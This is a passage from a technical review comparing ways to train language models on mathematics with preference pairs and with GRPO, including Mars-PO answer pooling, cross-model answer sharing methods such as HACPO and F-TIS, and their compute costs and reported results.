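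As an argument for training on the learner's own pairs, Tajwar and colleagues' result applies best to mathematics problems the learner solves occasionally. When the goal is shorter responses, a model that writes long ones can still produce some that are slightly shorter than others, and training can build on that difference. A mathematics answer check gives no credit for being close, so if all the learner's answers are wrong, repeated sampling produces no pairs.

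In the *Bridging* runs that mixed mathematics with general instructions, training skipped roughly half the mathematics problems in each batch because the model's answers were either all right or all wrong. Pooling answers across models could recover only the problems with no right answer.

Tajwar and colleagues also found a possible advantage to using answers from different models. When they trained a small model on pairs of its own responses, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs written by various models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the chosen responses became more likely. They think the larger model and the greater difference between the two responses both helped. That greater difference might also help pooled pairs avoid likelihood displacement.

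Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the better source of training answers changes as the learner improves. They trained chat models for two rounds on either the models' own answers or a stored dataset written by many models, and used the same reward model to label both. The table shows the gain in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points.

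| Learner | Stored answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on stored answers | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Llama, the strongest starting model, gained three times as much from its own answers as from the stored ones. Zephyr needed the stored answers first, then gained four times as much from its own. Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model needs varied examples of good answers, while a stronger one does better by refining what it already writes.

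Their rule for choosing a source is to score both sets of answers with the reward model and use the set that wins more often. The rule matched most of their results, but it failed for Zephyr after a first round of training on its own answers. For Mars-PO, the rule would mean training Llama on pooled answers at first, then switching to pairs of its own answers once it catches up. This is a guess, because in their experiments the stored data supplied both sides of each pair and the test measured chat quality.

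*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that too much on-policy data (the model's own answers) can make training unstable. The *Bridging* results show that this need not happen in mathematics, at least when answers can be checked reliably.

*P²-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for reducing hallucinations in models that interpret images, argues that DPO can't learn from answers the learner would never write. It says that as the reference model's probability for the chosen answer approaches zero, the log-ratio becomes infinite and the gradient vanishes. This is too strong as stated, because the log-ratio starts at zero however unlikely the answer is.

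A weaker version of the argument does hold, which is that the NLL term may matter more for pooled answers than for the learner's own. Suppose a 200-token pooled solution has a log-probability of −200 under the learner, compared with −40 for a solution in its own style. If training raises the pooled solution to −150 and leaves the rejected answer's log-probability unchanged, the margin at β = 0.1 is 5 and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. DPO then has little effect on this pair, although the learner still gives each token a probability of only about 47% on average, compared with 82% for a solution in its own style. The NLL term would push the chosen answer up about seven times as hard as DPO does.

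### Several models or more samples from the best one

There is a similar dispute about combining models at inference time. In a mixture of agents, several models each propose an answer, and an aggregator model reads them all and writes a final one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported consistently better results when the proposers were different models.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, compared asking several models with asking the best single model several times. On AlpacaEval 2, six answers from the strongest model gave a win rate of 65.7%, while one answer from each of six models gave 59.1%. They suspect that the earlier work used a weaker model for its single-model comparison.

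On MATH, the best of 13 mixtures of a mathematics model, a general model and a coding model scored 67.6%. When the same aggregator was given only the mathematics model's answers, the score was 68.4%, and when the mathematics model also did the aggregating, it was 69.8%. A single answer from the mathematics model scored 69.6%, two points higher than the best mixture.

Across about 70 combinations, Li and colleagues found that both the accuracy and the diversity of the proposed answers improved the MATH score, but accuracy mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in accuracy went with 4.7 extra points, compared with 2.8 for diversity. In one case, after a model had combined 30 of its own answers on a general knowledge test, adding a second model of similar strength raised accuracy by around 2 points, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5.

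These experiments tested how well mixtures of models answer questions, rather than how well a model learns from their outputs. Their aggregator had no answer key, so a weak model's mistakes could mislead it. Mars-PO's answer check removes those mistakes, so the accuracy penalty that hurt most of the mixtures should mostly disappear. The mixed pool still needs to be compared with one filled entirely by the best agent.

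### What each method costs

Sampling takes about the same compute whether three agents answer each problem 30 times or one agent answers it 90 times. On MATH's 7,500 training problems, both produce 675,000 answers per round. Mars-PO has an advantage when training all three agents, because they share one pool of answers. Giving each agent its own 90 answers per problem would require three times as many.

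Running the ranker uses up this saving. The arithmetic needed to process one answer is roughly proportional to the model's size. The Mars-PO agents have 7, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the ranker has 72 billion. At the agents' starting accuracies, about 55 of the 90 answers to a MATH problem are correct and need a score. The table gives the computation per problem, where one unit is one pass of a 1-billion-parameter model over one answer.

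| | Mars-PO, three learners | Own pairs, one learner | Own pairs, three learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers sampled | 90 | 90 | 270 |
| Sampling | 660 | 660 | 1,980 |
| Ranking | about 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total before training | about 4,660 | 660 | 1,980 |

By this estimate, Mars-PO uses more than twice as much compute as three separate own-pair runs. The difference in running time would be smaller, because a ranker can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, while an agent must generate them one by one. A 7-billion-parameter ranker would reduce the total to about 1,050, so Mars-PO would use less compute than the three separate runs. Choosing correct answers at random would use even less and would test whether the ranking helps.

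Mars-PO also needs more memory. The ranker's parameters take about 144 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it needs at least two of the 80-gigabyte processors that Lou and colleagues used, while each agent fits on one. Running several model families also takes extra engineering, since each has its own prompt format and way of presenting a final answer.

Own-pair methods take more work if they sample continually. Pan and colleagues point out that online training requires frequent judgements from a person or a reward model. In mathematics, an answer check supplies those judgements with almost no effort, so only the sampling adds much work. The *Bridging* results suggest that sampling new answers every 100 updates is enough, while Mars-PO may go 21,000 updates between rounds. Sampling more often might therefore improve Mars-PO too.

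Reusing answers also reduces the amount of sampling needed. Tajwar and colleagues found that, for a method that imitates its best samples, two updates on each sample worked better than one, but heavy reuse made results worse. Mars-PO could keep its pooled solutions from one round to the next, since most of them are off-policy for most learners anyway. It would still need new negatives, because a learner's mistakes soon change.

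Licences can also prevent some teams from training on other models' output, because some developers forbid it or attach conditions. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. The Llama 3.1 licence allows it, but anyone who distributes the resulting model must begin its name with "Llama". Best-of-n pairs avoid most of these problems because the learner trains only on its own output. For self-play, the licence of the reference solutions matters instead.

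Pooling may also lose some of its advantage over several rounds. All three agents train towards the same solutions, so they should gradually begin to solve the same problems in the same ways. Measuring the overlap between the problems they solve before each round would show how quickly this happens.

| | Pooled positives, own negatives | Best-of-n pairs | Self-play pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems the learner never solves | Usable if another agent solves them | No pairs | Usable if the dataset has a written solution |
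| Familiarity of the chosen answer | Low, unless the learner wrote it | High | Usually low at first, rising with each round |
| Source cue | Grows with the other agents' share of the pool | None from authorship | Complete at first, weaker as the learner comes to resemble the reference |
| Diversity over rounds | Agents may converge on the same solutions | Limited to what the learner can sample; voting still helped after four rounds | Fixed set of chosen answers |
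| Main cost | Several models and a large ranker | Repeated sampling from one model | Written solutions, plus sampling from one model |

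## Later experiments on models that share answers

Since Lou and colleagues published Mars-PO in 2024, reinforcement learning on checked answers has become the main way to train reasoning. According to *AIPO* (2026), this training has produced much of the recent progress, but a model's existing knowledge and strategies still limit what it can discover. Several teams have tried to overcome that limit by letting models learn from each other's answers during training. None of them used DPO on pooled correct answers and the learner's own errors, but they made some comparisons missing from the Mars-PO paper.

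### When a group of answers gives no signal

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, or a close variant. For each problem, the learner samples a group of *G* answers, and an answer check gives each one a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each answer against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

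Training makes answers with a positive score, or advantage, more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the learner's training.

A correct answer from another model can fill this gap. When one is added to a group of eight failures, it gets an advantage of 2.83 and each failure gets −0.35. The update then raises the probability of the other model's correct answer and lowers the probability of the learner's own mistakes, much as training on a Mars-PO pair does.

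GRPO is designed for answers the learner wrote itself, which makes it difficult to use with answers from other models. It multiplies each advantage by an importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current learner divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It also limits the effect of ratios far from 1, typically those outside 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio starts at 1 for the learner's own fresh samples, but it can start far from 1 for another model's answers.

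### Sharing right and wrong answers

The simplest approach is to ignore this difference and treat every shared answer as the learner's own. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small Qwen models in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished at 58% on MATH, compared with 69% when the importance ratio used the other model's actual probabilities. Qwen3-1.7B-Base peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%. In *F-TIS*, Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) also found that Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters did much worse on GSM8K with uncorrected sharing than when they trained alone.

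Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method called HACPO to make sharing work between different models. Every model answers the same problems independently and trains on everyone's answers, right and wrong. Suppose a learner solves 30% of the problems in a batch and its partner solves 60%. On one problem, the learner gets two of eight answers right and the partner gets six. HACPO makes four corrections:

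1. It adjusts the average that answers must beat. A plain average over both models would be 0.5, which is a high bar for the learner. HACPO multiplies the partner's success rate by the ratio of the two models' overall accuracies, here one half, which lowers the bar to 0.31.
2. It weights the partner's answers by relative accuracy. They count double for the learner, while the learner's answers count half for the partner.
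3. It gives less weight to unfamiliar answers. HACPO uses an importance ratio for the whole answer, adjusted for length, and multiplies it by a power of itself when it is below 1. A ratio of 0.9 becomes a weight of 0.81 or 0.66, depending on the setting.
4. It ignores partner answers whose ratio falls outside a range that starts at 0.8 to 1.0. The lower limit rises with each update within a batch, so the partner's answers do not dominate the later updates.

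The first two corrections mattered mainly for the weaker model. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the first correction lowered the 1.7B model's average from 49.3% to 46.5%, and removing the second lowered it to 46.2%. The 4B model's average fell by 1.5 and 0.1 points, respectively.

The table shows results, averaged over seven mathematics tests, for two models from different families trained on the MATH problems. The models trained alone used GSPO, a variant of GRPO with one importance ratio per answer. HACPO builds on GSPO.

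| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 28.9 |
| Alone | 57.8 | 35.1 |
| Alone, twice the samples and updates | 57.5 | 33.4 |
| Uncorrected sharing | 52.6 | 29.4 |
| HACPO | 59.7 | 39.0 |

Some of these figures are wrong. Llama's seven HACPO scores average 37.2%, not 39.0%, so its lead over the doubled run is 3.8 points rather than 5.6. The uncorrected results are more doubtful. Qwen's seven scores are identical to those printed for its pairing with Qwen3-8B-Base, and Llama's are identical to those printed for its pairing with a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Two separate runs would almost never match on all seven tests, so someone probably copied these rows. Other evidence still counts against uncorrected sharing. Liu and colleagues and Blagoev and colleagues found the same problem, and it also appeared in another of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, where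 Qwen3-4B reached 68.4% alone but only 58.3% when it shared answers with its instruction-tuned version without corrections.

### Another model or more samples

The doubled run in the table gives a single model 16 samples per problem, the same number that a HACPO learner gets from itself and its partner combined. This avoids the unequal sampling budgets that complicate the Mars-PO comparison.

With this baseline's doubled samples and updates, though, four of the seven models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored lower than with ordinary training. Their headline gain of 3.6 points compares HACPO with the doubled run. Comparing it with each model's best result when trained alone, and correcting Llama's average, reduces the gain to about 2.4 points. Two of the seven tests are also very small. One extra correct answer on AMC23, which has 40 problems, moves the overall average by about 0.4 points.

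The most convincing result comes from repeating the experiment over five random seeds with the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. HACPO beat the doubled run on MATH-500 every time, by an average of 2.8 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger. For this pair at least, answers from another model helped more than additional answers from the same one.

Zhang and colleagues also trained three small models from different families together, as Mars-PO does. HACPO raised the average score by 1.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 1.8 for Llama3.2-1B-Instruct and 1.9 for Gemma3-1B-Instruct, compared with training each model alone on three times the samples. The larger group did not obviously help, since the Qwen model did slightly better when its only partner was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen (49.3% compared with 48.7%).

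Zhang and colleagues tested whether the smaller model simply copies the larger one by freezing the larger, 4-billion-parameter model and training only the smaller one. The smaller model reached 45.2%, compared with 46.7% when trained alone and 49.3% when both models trained. They take this as evidence that learning in both directions matters. But the frozen partner was an untrained base model with an average of 41.2%, so the smaller model probably soon overtook it. In a fairer comparison, they first trained the larger model to 57.5% and then distilled it into the smaller one, which reached 46.0%. That run used a different training method, so it doesn't show how well a fixed pool of good answers would work.

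The stronger model benefited too. On 627 of 7,424 problems (8.4%), the smaller model had the higher success rate, and on some of these the larger one had no correct answer. Chance must explain part of this figure. If both models solve a problem half the time, the smaller one will score higher on 40% of such problems when each model is sampled eight times. Still, the larger model's gain appeared with all five seeds. In Mars-PO, by contrast, the strongest agent barely improved. It had less room to improve, but it also received only the other agents' correct answers. HACPO gives the stronger model its partner's mistakes as well, and no experiment shows whether the correct answers or the mistakes helped.

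Sharing answers can appear to help even when the models start out identical. Amico, Andrade and colleagues (*Sharing is Caring*, 2025) trained eight copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B on generated puzzles in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. Their method, SAPO, lets each copy replace some of its groups of answers with groups from the others, without correcting for which copy wrote each answer. The table shows the total reward the eight copies earned during training.

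| Groups per round, own and shared | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 562 |
| 6 and 2 | 854 |
| 4 and 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 and 6 | 946 |

An even split produced 94% more reward than no sharing. But the copies that shared could first discard groups in which every advantage was zero, while those that trained alone had to use every group they sampled. Much of the gain may come from this filter, which a single model could also apply by sampling more problems. Heavy sharing also made rewards rise and fall sharply during training. In a public trial on thousands of volunteers' machines, without the filter, Qwen2.5-0.5B still did better with sharing, but the stronger Qwen3-0.6B did about the same with or without it.

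### Sharing only when the learner fails

Liu and colleagues added three forms of sharing to GRPO and compared them. In Peer Rollout Pooling, the learner trains on every model's answers. In Cross-Policy GRPO Advantage Sharing, the learner trains only on its own answers but scores them partly against the other models' rewards. In Success-Gated Transfer, the learner receives another model's correct answer only if all its own samples were wrong.

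The loss for Success-Gated Transfer is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda\,g(x)\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)}{|y^*|}$$

where *g*(*x*) is 1 if the learner failed on all five of its samples and another model succeeded, and 0 otherwise. The correct answer *y\** is a random choice from the other models' successes, and λ is 0.1. The added part has the same form as the NLL term in Mars-PO, but it applies to far fewer problems.

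Success-Gated Transfer gave the best average result on MATH when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained together. Liu and colleagues argue that this is because it supplies a correct solution only on problems where the learner has none, and leaves ordinary GRPO unchanged on the rest. Pooling all the answers brings in many that the learner would be unlikely to write, even on problems it can already solve. Sharing only rewards is stable, but it doesn't give the learner solutions it has never found.

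They also tested whether the models would do just as well if they trained separately and learned from each other afterwards. The table gives the gain on MATH over the pretrained model, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| GRPO, then supervised training on the partner's correct answers | 8.8 | 14.6 |
| GRPO with Success-Gated Transfer | 17.9 | 25.3 |

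Liu and colleagues trained each configuration once. The 1.0-point advantage over GRPO for the first model is within sampling error, while the 3.8-point advantage for the second is about four standard errors. Supervised training after GRPO undid much of what the models had learned. This doesn't prove that the restriction to failed problems caused the difference, because the supervised run also covered problems the learner could already solve, came after GRPO instead of alongside it, and used a learning rate 20 times higher.

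The transfers were rare. In a batch of 256 MATH problems, each learner in two pairs of models received the other model's answer on six to nine problems. Both models failed every time on another 56 to 61 problems. One partner therefore supplied a correct answer for about 10% to 13% of the problems on which the learner had failed five times.

This measurement helps test the first of the four premises behind Mars-PO, that the pool contains correct answers the learner lacks. In a separate test with one answer per problem, the partner solved 21% to 26% of the problems the learner missed. The share was smaller after five attempts each because the remaining problems were hard for both models. Mars-PO takes 30 or 40 samples per problem, so it probably has even fewer problems that only another agent can solve, although its agents are larger and come from three developers.

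The transfers are so rare that they added only 21,168 training tokens to a batch of about 3.2 million, or 0.65%. By contrast, pooling all the answers required the learner to score an entire extra batch.

Liu and colleagues also measured how probable these transferred answers were under the model receiving them. From the losses they report, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B typically assigned a probability of 72% to each token of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base assigned 79% to each token of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's. The probabilities were lower between model families, at 58% for Phi-4-mini on Qwen3-4B-Base's answers and 45% for Qwen3-4B-Base on Phi-4-mini's. Mars-PO's pairs could well involve gaps of this size, since its three agents all come from different families.

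In a broader test, Liu and colleagues trained four groups of models for 50 steps on a mixture of MATH and six sets of science, common-sense and reading questions. Success-Gated Transfer roughly matched ordinary GRPO on MATH. The largest gains, of 10 to 30 points on several of the other sets, came from pairing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Ministral-3B-Instruct.

Formatting may account for many of those points. The answer check accepted only an exact match inside a box command, and several of the models began with low scores under this rule. A partner's correct answer shows the learner how to format an answer as well as how to reach it. Amico and colleagues dropped their separate reward for formatting because the right format spread so quickly between models in their experiments.

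### Whose wrong answers to learn from

Blagoev and colleagues' method, F-TIS, keeps correct answers from any model but discards another model's wrong answers if they differ too much from what the learner would write. The learner's own wrong answers are always close enough to keep.

They argue that a good answer gives the learner a target, even if the answer is unfamiliar. Lowering the probability of an unfamiliar bad answer provides no target and can make gibberish more likely, which resembles the squeezing effect in DPO.

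The filter helped even without other corrections. In the experiment where uncorrected sharing had badly damaged both Qwen models, discarding the distant wrong answers prevented the collapse and brought both close to what they achieved alone. This is better evidence for Mars-PO's use of each model's own errors as negatives than anything in the original paper, because both runs applied the same rule to correct answers and differed only in the wrong ones. The experiment still doesn't compare the learner's errors with another model's, because the filter removed bad data rather than replacing it with better data. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with a looser filter than with the strictest one, perhaps because some unfamiliar mistakes helped it explore.

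F-TIS also limits the weight of any one token and, in most experiments, has one model write the whole group of answers to a problem. When a group mixed answers from two models, the larger model did worse. Blagoev and colleagues had expected this because the learner's answers are then compared with an average that includes another model's results. HACPO's first correction addresses the same problem.

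After training on GSM8K, the models did about as well together as alone on that test. The table shows their accuracy on MATH-500, which they had not trained on.

| Learner | Alone | Training partner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.6 | Qwen2.5-3B | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.6 | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5 | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.0 |
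| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.8 | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 47.8 | Qwen2.5-3B | 53.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter coding model gained 11 points when trained with a smaller partner, while the general model of the same size lost accuracy with every partner, including a version of itself that trained only a small set of added parameters. With 500 problems, the standard error of each difference is about 3 points. All of a model's comparisons also use the same solo run as the baseline, so an unusually good solo run could explain all of the general model's losses, and an unusually bad one could explain part of the coding model's gains. The results show that a weaker model can sometimes benefit, but they provide little evidence that a stronger one does.

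### Models that discuss their answers

In *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the models read each other's solutions before writing a final answer. They cooperate on problems they are likely to get wrong and compete on easier ones. The method then adjusts each answer's reward by comparing it with the rewards of the other model's answers, and trains each model with GRPO. Each model works alone at test time.

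The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the Mars-PO agents, averaged over five seeds.

| Training | MATH-500 | Average of five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 34.0 |
| DPO, one model | 50.1 | 36.2 |
| GRPO, one model | 52.3 | 37.7 |
| Interactive Learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 | 40.9 |
| Interactive Learning with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.4 | 40.4 |

Both Qwen models also scored 1.8 to 2.0 points above GRPO on average. The larger Qwen was no better as a partner for Llama than the smaller one. Adding a third model raised all three averages by about 0.5 to 1 point in a single run.

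Part of the benefit did not depend on reading another model's solutions. In one run with the smaller Qwen, Llama averaged 41.5% with the full method, 39.1% with discussion alone and 40.1% with the reward adjustment alone. The comparison with GRPO may also be uneven. A general reward model scored the answers, but Lin and colleagues used the answer key to keep a model's first answer when discussion changed it from right to wrong. If the single-model runs used only the reward model's scores, the Interactive Learning runs used better information about which answers were right.

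The DPO result, a modest gain for the same Llama model, adds to the doubts about Lou and colleagues' own-pair baseline.

### What carries over to preference pairs

The methods differ most in what they do with wrong answers.

| Method | Other models' correct answers | Other models' wrong answers | Learner's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-PO | Chosen | Unused | Rejected |
| HACPO | Pushed up, unless too unfamiliar | Pushed down, unless too unfamiliar | Pushed down |
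| Success-Gated Transfer | Imitated if the learner has none | Unused | Pushed down if the learner also has a right answer |
| F-TIS | Pushed up | Pushed down only if familiar | Pushed down |
| SAPO | Pushed up | Pushed down | Pushed down |
| Interactive Learning | Read in discussion | Read in discussion | Pushed down relative to better answers |

GRPO and DPO did about equally well in the *Bridging* experiments when DPO used fresh samples, so the choice between them should have little effect on whether another model's solutions can help. HACPO's results over five seeds therefore make it more plausible that part of Llama's gain in Mars-PO came from the other agents and not just from having more answers. They also suggest that a realistic size for that part is about 3 points on MATH-500 for models with much room to improve.

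None of these methods used a 72-billion-parameter ranker to choose among correct answers. Success-Gated Transfer picked one at random and still helped at least one of its two main learners. This weakens the case for using a ranker, although ranking might still help.

Uncorrected sharing is less of a concern for Mars-PO. GRPO's update is meant to improve the learner's average reward on its own answers, so samples from other models distort it unless the importance ratio corrects for them, whereas DPO requires only a label for which of two answers is better. Mars-PO also never trains on other agents' mistakes, which seem to cause much of the harm. However, it pushes the learner hard towards correct answers to which the learner assigns low probability, while HACPO gives such answers less weight. Mars-PO could similarly leave out pooled answers whose average token probability under the learner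 is very low, but this would also remove some of the solutions that the learner most lacks.

These methods also sample new answers every few updates, so the models improve together, whereas Mars-PO may make thousands of updates on one set of answers. The frozen-partner result suggests that answers from an outdated model can hold a learner back.

The new experiments are least informative about the source cue. In HACPO and SAPO, every model writes both right and wrong answers, so knowing which model wrote an answer helps much less in predicting its label than it does in Mars-PO. Success-Gated Transfer takes all its added answers from other models but doesn't contrast them with anything, so the loss has no difference in style to exaggerate.

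A small change to Success-Gated Transfer could make it a direct test of Mars-PO's pairs. On each problem where the added loss applies, Liu and colleagues' program already computes the learner's probabilities for its own wrong answer and the other model's correct one, but the loss uses only the correct answer. Replacing that loss with DPO on the two answers would show whether including the learner's wrong answer helps more than training on the correct answer alone.
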